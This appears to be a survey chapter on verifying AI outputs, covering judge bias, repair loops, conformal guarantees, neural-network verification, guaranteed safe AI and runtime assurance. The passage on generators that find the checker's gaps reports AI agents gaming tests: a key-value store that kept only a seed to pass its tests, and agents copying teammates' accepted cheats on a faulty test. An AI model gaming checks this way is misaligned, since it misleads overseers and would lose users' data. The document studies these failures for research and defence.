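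Predictability may explain part of the bias that judges show towards their own model family. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a judge favours text that is predictable to it, and a generator of the same family produces such text. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured customer-service replies from their own family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others.

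Agents that write their own tests can also approve wrong programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 physical simulation programs that AI agents had finished and submitted but that failed independent checks. One program passed all of its agent's tests and then failed all six independent ones. For 55% of the 249 programs, the agent had both chosen unsuitable test cases and relied on general consistency checks, which a wrong simulation can easily pass.

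### When repair does damage

Many systems ask a model to repair a rejected answer instead of starting again. If the checker wrongly rejects a right answer, the repair may break it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two further numbers. Let α be the chance that a repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and β the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a share Q of answers is right and the system repairs all of them, the new share is

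Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

If each round of checking corrects a wrong answer with probability α and makes a right answer wrong with probability β, the share of right answers, Q, stays the same when Q = α/(α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that share is 75%. If 50% of the answers are right at the start, 60% are right after one round and 66% after two. If 90% are right at the start, the share falls to 84% after one round. More rounds move both shares closer to 75%.

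The same calculation gives the stopping rule for their system, VRR-Stop. If the current answer is right with probability b, one more repair changes that probability by (1 − b)α − bβ, so the system should repair only while b is below α/(α + β). To estimate b, VRR-Stop collects eight verdicts from the checker on each answer and combines them by Bayes' rule. For example, if b is 0.7 before the vote, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, six acceptances out of eight raise b to 0.94, provided the verdicts are independent. Wu and colleagues estimate t and f from repeated verdicts, and α and β from at most 300 labelled repairs.

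They tested the rule with small open models. Each figure below is the percentage of final answers that were right. In the two settings with mismatched prompts, they had deliberately made the repairs harmful:

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-3B, mismatched prompts | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
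| Llama-3-8B, mismatched prompts | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the second row, where VRR-Stop beats five compulsory repairs by 60.6 percentage points. But its lead over making no repairs is 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In this setting, the rule helped mainly by stopping the system from making harmful repairs. In the favourable setting, five repairs did better than any of the cautious methods.

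In the Llama row, the checker accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate (t − f was 0.03), so its verdicts contained hardly any information about b. VRR-Stop estimated its parameters incorrectly and turned most of the right answers into wrong ones. VRR-Guard, the fallback for such cases, doesn't estimate any parameters. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the current one.

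The acceptance rate can rise during repair even as the answers get worse. If Q is the share of answers that are right, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then it accepts f + (t − f)Q of all answers. When t and f are fixed and t is above f, this rate rises only if Q does. But repair can raise f by making wrong answers look more convincing. If Q falls from 70% to 50% while f rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and t stays at 0.9, acceptance rises from 69% to 75%. Of 500 runs with mismatched prompts, 55% included a repair that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the checker accepted 24% of these repairs by majority vote.

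A lenient checker can also prevent needed repairs. When Jin and colleagues let their medical models revise their answers over five rounds, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers in any data set ended up right, and at least two thirds ended up wrong but accepted.

### Generators that find the checker's gaps

So far, f has been an average over the errors a generator happens to make. That average no longer applies if a system searches for answers that pass, because the search selects for errors that the checker accepts. If it succeeds in finding them, f approaches 1 and an acceptance carries almost no information.

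*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a faulty program passing its correctness tests. In the paper's system, Jitskit, AI agents write a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a key and returns it on request, and then improve its speed over many rounds. After about twelve rounds without progress, the speed suddenly increased roughly sixfold, and the program still passed the tests. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that it no longer stored the values. The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed, so the program kept only a 16-byte seed and recomputed the value whenever a test read it. A real user's data can't be recomputed this way and would have been lost.

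The tests checked whether the data read from the store matched the data written to it, which seems to be all a store has to do. Liu and colleagues fixed this by using values with hidden randomness, and they recommend tests that restart the program or put its memory under pressure. They also added an AI auditor that regularly reads the code, looks for code that exploits weaknesses in the tests, and writes new tests. They think specifications will always leave something out, because the people who write them rely on common sense that an optimising agent does not apply.

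Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told the story in a keynote and asked whether anyone would think to specify that a store must store values. In Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a formal-methods specialist reports the talk and replies that he would have written that requirement first. Obvious requirements can be added to a specification, but if one is left out, a system that searches thousands of variants can find one that passes without meeting it.

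An agent can also learn such a trick from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but an honest agent could report the test or submit a correct program that failed it. For this checker t is 0, so the accepted-answer formula gives 0 for any generator. When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

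In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a very low false acceptance rate f. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record. The record of rejected work had made the generators worse, so attempts that share such a record are not independent.

Agents cheated less when they started fresh. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Behavior also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it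 saw an accepted cheat. These percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a faulty test.

### Combining several weak checkers

As with proof kernels, a second checker helps most if it fails independently of the first. Suppose each checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the generator is right once in a thousand attempts. An answer accepted by one checker then has a 9% chance of being right. If the second checker's errors are independent, an answer accepted by both has a 91% chance. But if the second checker accepts 90% of the wrong answers that the first accepts, the chance rises only to 10%.

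Language-model judges are closer to the second case. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 84 items on which another judge had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

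A majority vote over such judges can make accepted answers less reliable. The odds that an accepted answer is correct depend on t/f, which falls if the extra votes raise f by a larger factor than t. On the mathematics problems, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised t from 93.1% to 95.5% and f from 50.7% to 53.4%, so t/f fell slightly, though the actual success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, it added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly.

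More elaborate ways of combining checkers are just as uneven. Weaver, which merges the scores of many weak checkers, picked a right answer 86–93% of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA its rate was about 43%, worse than that of a single judge. Iyengar therefore recommends testing the checkers on a small labelled sample before deciding how to use them, and again whenever the generator changes.

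A second check is most useful when it adds evidence. Jin and colleagues had a model find a visual difference between its answer and a rival one, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A new session then examined the image for that detail alone, without seeing either answer. The system kept the original answer only if the observation supported it. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6% relative to the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer, even though the same model did every step.

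### Declining to answer

The simplest protection is to abstain. A system can return "unknown" when the accepted-answer formula gives an estimate below c/(1 + c), or when it has needed suspiciously many attempts. This loses some right answers. In Iyengar's data, an agent with one attempt solved 32.5% of software issues, but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve each solution, because the checker rejected some good solutions and the agent could not try again.

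The rule also needs a good estimate of f. As with the rate of "unknown", a perfect record on 300 wrong answers shows only that f is probably below 1%, and only for errors like those tested. That bound is much too loose for a generator that is right once in a thousand attempts. For 99% of its accepted answers to be right, f has to be about 0.001%, and confirming that requires a perfect record on roughly 300,000 wrong answers.

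### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can turn an unreliable score into a stated error rate. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models by deleting doubtful claims from an answer. Suppose a model's answer consists of several separate claims, and a checker gives each a positive score for how likely it is to be true. The system keeps the claims that score above a cut-off, which its operator chooses as follows:

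1. Collect n typical questions, have the model answer them, and have experts mark each claim true or false.
2. For each answer, note r, the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if every claim is true. A cut-off of r or more would remove all the false claims from that answer.
3. Sort the n values of r and use the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the operator will tolerate. (This α has nothing to do with repair.)

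For n = 99 and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. Now a new question arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its own r is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. A false claim survives only if r is above the cut-off, which means one of the top ten places, so this happens at most 10% of the time. In general,

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

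The proof assumes only that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It holds for any model and any quality of scores, but if the scores are useless, the cut-off will be so high that the system deletes nearly everything.

The probability is an average over the new question and the choice of the 99 old ones. It isn't the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose that 90% of questions are routine and the system leaves a false claim in 5% of those answers, while the other 10% are hard and it does so in 55%. The average is

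0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%,

so the guarantee holds, although a user with a hard question will more likely than not get a false claim. An operator who can recognise hard questions in advance can calibrate a separate cut-off for them. But without further assumptions, no useful method can give such a guarantee for every individual question.

The guarantee is weaker in practice for two more reasons. First, an answer counts as correct if the system has deleted every claim in it. If that happens to 40% of answers, an overall error rate of 10% means one in six of the remaining answers contains a false claim. Second, 99 questions are a small sample, so the true success rate of a cut-off based on them can easily be anywhere between about 83% and 95%.

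If the inputs change, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose hard questions come to make up half of the total in the same example. The error rate is then

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%,

with the same model, checker and cut-off. Nothing in the system's output would necessarily reveal the change, since the scores can look normal while more of the surviving claims are false. A new version of the generator has the same effect if its false claims score higher, and so does a loop that resamples until enough claims survive, unless the operator calibrated the whole loop.

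Using a different statistical correction, Li measured how much harm an outdated calibration can do. When he used error rates from the previous version of a coding agent to correct the judges' verdicts on the new one, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. He recommends having people or tests label a sample of the current version's outputs, which means repeating part of the calibration with every release.

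## Can the learned model be verified instead of each output?

If someone could prove that a model behaves correctly on every input, nobody would have to check its answers one by one. Euclid's algorithm has such a proof. For neural networks, researchers can so far prove only narrow properties, and mostly of small networks.

A trained network is a fixed function Φ that turns one list of numbers into another. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem as follows: given a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, show that

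Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photo of a cat by at most 2/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. S would contain every output in which some other label scores at least as high as "cat". X has far too many members to test one by one, so a verification tool has to reason about all of them at once.

### A network with two units

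Most of the networks in this field combine weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Here is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound is above 0.6, so this doesn't prove the specification. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0. No input gives both, since h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is then 1 too.

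A better method bounds each unit by a straight line, which keeps track of x. Over the whole range, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≥ (2x − 1)/4, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 3/4.

This is closer, but still above 0.6. A branch-and-bound tool now splits the range and treats each part separately. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly x, and the line h₂ ≥ (2x − 1)/2 gives

y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 1/2.

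So y is at most 0.5 everywhere, which proves the specification. If one of the parts had still failed, the tool would have split it again or looked for a counterexample in it.

Other tools represent sets of values as zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that in a zonotope, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The shared variables preserve the connection between quantities, so x − x is exactly 0, whereas interval bounds for an x between −1 and 1 would give a range of −2 to 2. A verifier can also give each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver.

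With enough splitting, these methods can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, which means they sometimes return "unknown".

### From ACAS Xu to 138 million parameters

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

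Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network, which makes 186 tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

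α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, won the competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, checked for stability | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
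| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The difficulty depends heavily on how large the input region is and how many units can be either on or off within it. Image tasks typically cover only a small neighbourhood of one picture, while the controller's task covers a whole region of physical states. Only one other tool solved all 80 instances, and the next best solved nine. The ACAS Xu properties concern single advisories, so proving that two aircraft stay apart would also require a model of how they move.

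Developers can train classifiers to be easier to verify, but the proofs still cover only some of their answers. One such network labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% kept the right label when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of tasks its own developers had designed with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. That is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, since ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere.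 Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a proof with every positive verdict, so that a separate program could check it.

### Why nobody can specify "its answers are true"

The language model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, more than 800 times as many as VGG-16. The number of possible inputs is an even greater obstacle to verification, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text up to the chosen length. To avoid this, the verifier needs both access to the model's structure and a set of texts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern.

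One set of competition tasks applies verification to language, which is far from the usual setting. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. One of these networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated paraphrases of each question and drew a box around the resulting points. The best tools proved that the small network gave the right label throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases, and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any actual sentence. The proofs cover neither paraphrases that fall outside the box nor the language model that produces the numbers.

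Even a much faster verifier could not prove that a model's answers are true, because someone would first have to write a formula for the set S of false answers. For a single question, a developer who already knows the answer can do this. A formula for all questions would have to separate every true statement from every false one. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can do this even for statements of arithmetic. A richer language can define arithmetical truth, but no program can decide it in every case. For statements about people and events, the formula would also need to include an accurate description of the world.

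Even when a subject has a precise specification, a model can be proved to meet it only if the model is right on every input. Charton's best network for greatest common divisors was right on 97.6% of random pairs. Because it sometimes fails, no tool can prove that it always returns the greatest common divisor. A checker that tests each answer can still identify the correct ones, so they can be used.

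### Learned steps with a classical fallback

In numerical optimisation, a method can have a convergence guarantee even if one of its components is learned and unreliable. Optimisation solvers improve a trial solution step by step. A trained network can often suggest better steps than a classical formula, but *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) notes that the solver may then no longer converge. A safeguard restores the guarantee by using a classical step whenever the learned step fails a test.

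*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a general version. Let T(x) be the point that one classical step reaches from x. At a solution, T(x) = x, so the distance between x and T(x), the residual, measures how much is left to do. The method keeps a benchmark μ, which starts as the residual of the first point, and repeats the following steps:

1. The network proposes a point y.
2. If the residual of y is at most, say, 0.9μ, the method moves to y.
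3. Otherwise it ignores y and moves to T(x).
4. It updates μ by a fixed rule, for example by setting it to the residual of the last accepted proposal.

Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 3)² and each classical step goes halfway to 3. From x = 11, the classical step would lead to 7, so μ is 4. If the network proposes 4, the residual is 0.5, so the method accepts the proposal and μ becomes 0.5. If the network next proposes 20, the residual is 8.5, so the method rejects 20 and takes the classical step from 4 to 3.5.

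If the problem is convex and has a solution, the method converges however bad the network is. If the method accepts infinitely many of the network's proposals, μ falls by at least 10% each time and approaches zero, and the classical steps in between never increase the residual. If it accepts finitely many, it eventually takes only classical steps, which converge by the classical theorem. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) proves convergence for a related method that measures progress by the quantity being minimised.

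The safeguard takes extra computation because calculating the residual of y requires a classical step from y. Even an accepted proposal therefore takes one classical step plus a run of the network. If a network run takes as much computation as a classical step, a learned step helps only if it makes more progress than two classical steps. A network whose proposals always fail can make the solver up to three times slower than the classical method. The method in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) limits this slowdown. If a learned step size does badly, the method calculates one extra update and uses the safe step size from then on, so it also loses any later gains from learning.

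The convergence guarantee covers only the steps that the safeguard controls. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), the network only suggests the length of a trial step, and a test checks whether the step reduces the objective enough. If the tested fallback finds no acceptable step, the software can switch to an optional emergency routine, which the convergence proof explicitly excludes.

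Language models rarely fit this scheme, because it needs a progress measure computable without knowing the answer and a classical method that works by itself. Theorem proving has a classical fallback, an exhaustive search through all possible proofs, but it is far too slow to be useful.

### Does the halting problem settle the matter?

Some researchers argue that verifying AI models is impossible in principle, because a model is a program and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of programs. For example, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to show that no program can decide for every AI system whether it would harm people. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes the stronger claim that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", which is wrong as a general statement. Lamé's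 theorem, for example, gives a maximum number of divisions for Euclid's algorithm before anyone runs it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary models. Developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that every resulting model is proven to have it. Halting is one such property, since a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes and a step counter can make a sampling loop finish too.

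They also describe a way to give any halting model a guarantee. A judge function takes the input and the output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a default that the judge approves. This is a generate-and-check loop that makes one attempt and returns a default answer instead of "unknown".

Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable. That is true only if its inputs are also limited in size. For any program p, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs p for n steps, and gives a bad output if p has stopped by then and a good one otherwise. The second program always halts, but it gives a good output for every n exactly when p runs forever. Deciding whether all its outputs are good would therefore solve the halting problem.

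If a model has a limited number of possible inputs, one can in principle test them all. Melo and colleagues suggest that about 2⁸⁰ states is tractable, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more five-token prompts than that. Proving properties by construction avoids this search, but nobody has a set of components from which to build a capable language model whose answers are provably acceptable.

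Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function exists, but concede that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. They also assume that every input has some acceptable default output. A judge that checks one output at a time can miss harm that an agent causes through a series of individually acceptable actions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a three-part framework for extending such guarantees to the physical world. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A checker accepts the system only if there is a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

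Such a proof can be a function V that assigns a number to every state of a system such as a power grid. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 in every blackout state, and never rises on average from one moment to the next while the controller is running. Then the chance of ever reaching a blackout from a starting state s₀ is at most V(s₀), because a higher chance would push the average of V above its starting value. If V(s₀) is 0.000001, the risk is at most one in a million, provided the world model is right. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training networks to find such functions and having a small trusted checker confirm them.

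Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof concerns symbols and can never guarantee anything about the world. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he thought nobody could build an accurate enough world model or collect the data to run it. He also doubted that AI would become good enough at this work before it became dangerous. He noted that a proof about a physical device is useful only if someone inspects the device.

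Defenders of the approach reply that a world model need not predict everything. It can use ranges where exact values are unknown, though wide ranges may make the proof impossible. They also point out that engineers need to prove a part correct only once and can then use it in larger systems. Evidence from chip design supports both sides. Engineers have proved a high-precision division circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing, but they still rely on simulation and random tests for complete chips.

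AI systems produced millions of lines of proof in 2026, which undercuts Dickson's doubts about their ability to write proofs. But those proofs concern mathematics and software, so they do little to address his objection about modelling biology or human behaviour. Ammann largely accepts his point about inspection, that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the actual system. She also plans monitors that compare the world model with new observations.

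Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that people don't have to deploy the neural network itself. They could instead have a network write an ordinary program, with a proof that it meets its specification, and deploy that program. This avoids verifying the network, but it works only for tasks that an ordinary program can do and someone can specify.

The programme that Ammann now directs began in 2024 under Dalrymple at ARIA, a British government research agency. It aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a planned machine-learning project because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved the project's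 £18 million towards tools for modelling and proof.

By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely and had shifted the programme's aim to making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. It is focusing first on cybersecurity, where the world model can be little more than a description of a computer, though power grids and clinical trials remain possible uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware.

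## What does safety-critical use require beyond a checker?

A loop with a sound checker and a limit on attempts returns either a correct answer or "unknown". A mathematician who gets "unknown" can try again later, but an aircraft needs an acceptable command by the deadline in every control cycle. It keeps flying while its computer searches, and leaving the controls unchanged is itself a command that may cause a crash.

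In Lamport's terms, "an acceptable command eventually arrives" is a liveness property. "An acceptable command arrives within half a second" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment, when the half second runs out. Engineers can guarantee it by proving that some simple component, not necessarily the learned generator, always has a command ready.

### An untrusted planner with a verified fallback

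The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, divides control of a machine among three components. The planner normally chooses the commands and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The fallback is a simple behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that engineers have proved to work. A decision module checks the planner's commands and switches to the fallback when necessary. Runtime assurance is the general term for systems that check a controller while it runs and override it if necessary.

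Checking that the machine is safe now is not enough, because it may already be unable to stay safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety constraints, from recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback can take over from that state and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on.

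Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s². From a speed of v m/s it stops within v²/16 metres, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it needs 25 metres. The planner chooses a new command every half second, and the decision module works out where each command would leave the car:

| Distance to wall | Planner's proposal | Distance left after half a second | Distance then needed to stop | Verdict |
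|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 39.6 m | 28.9 m | accept |
| 38 m | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.6 m | 28.9 m | reject |
| 38 m | keep the same speed | 28.0 m | 25.0 m | accept |

If the planner offers only the second proposal, the fallback brakes, and the car stops with 13 metres to spare. The full cycle works like this:

1. While the car carries out the current command, the planner proposes one for the next half second.
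2. The checker predicts the state at the end of that half second and tests whether it is recoverable.
3. If a proposal passes before the deadline, the car carries it out.
4. If none passes, the fallback acts. It does not matter whether the checker rejected the proposals, the planner produced none, or a check ran out of time.

The safety proof uses an invariant, as in Floyd's method. The invariant is that the car is in a recoverable state at the start of every cycle. The check guarantees this after an accepted command, and the definition of "recoverable" guarantees it after a fallback command. The car therefore never hits the wall if it starts in a recoverable state, and the proof requires no assumptions about the planner.

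The checker must also meet the deadline. UAutomizer could not verify some correct ranking functions in 60 seconds, and here the whole cycle lasts half a second. Comparing a distance with v²/16 takes almost no time, but few machines have such a simple formula. For an aircraft, the checker can simulate the fallback from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as circling at a constant height. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions may become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

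*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the fallback needs no advance proof if the system checks its commands before relying on them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this type of design, in which the checker examines whole sequences of commands and the machine follows a stored safe sequence if the checker runs out of time. Even a neural network can then supply the fallback. In one case study, neural networks steered simulated groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

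### Ten attempts before the deadline

Suppose a planner has time for ten attempts in each cycle, and the checker accepts each one with probability 0.3. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

so the fallback acts in about 2.8% of cycles. With one cycle per second, that is about 100 times an hour.

In practice, some situations are harder than others. Suppose each attempt passes half the time in 60% of situations and never in the other 40%. The average is still 0.3, but the fallback now acts in

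0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.401,

or 40% of cycles. If all ten attempts always succeed or fail together, it acts in 70%. Hard situations also tend to last. A car in thick fog will probably still be in fog a second later, so the fallback may have to drive for minutes at a time.

The safety proof holds even if the planner fails in every cycle, though the car would then be useless. But frequent failures make the car less safe if the fallback is itself risky. Braking to a stop on a motorway, for example, can cause a rear-end collision. If each use of the fallback had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, using it 100 times an hour would cause one every 10,000 hours on average.

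The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) has a fallback of this kind. It verifies every recovery manoeuvre before carrying it out. If none passes, it brakes, and the braking does not have to pass the same check.

Language models are often too slow to plan within a control cycle, so a developer may have them plan further ahead. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a language model prepares a plan that the car can use for about four seconds. At every step, the surrounding software checks whether the plan has expired or traffic differs too much from the forecast. If so, the software issues a verified fallback command within one step and requests a new plan.

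### Runtime assurance in fighter jets

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a runtime assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the untrusted planner is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

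The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground.

Auto GCAS takes full control from the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more gradual method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The system, Guardrails, keeps simulating a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close the aircraft is to the edge of the region where this turn still works. As the aircraft nears the edge, Guardrails blends more of the fallback's command into the pilot's.

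In September 2024 the researchers flew 14 test scenarios in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft between its altitude limits and inside the permitted airspace every time. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. To keep the design simple, the researchers had limited only the g-force that Guardrails could command, and the aircraft did not follow those commands exactly. Their safety proof uses a simplified model of the aircraft. At 95% confidence, 14 successes in 14 scenarios are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%.

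AI agents have flown the same aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights in December 2022. Because the aircraft had a safety trip system, engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that AI agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights.

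Such rapid updates are a major attraction of runtime assurance. If the safety argument covers only the checker and the fallback, engineers can replace the planner without redoing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which a common certification method violates. That method relies on a measured false acceptance rate, so its safety argument does not carry over to a new planner.

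### What the safety proof assumes

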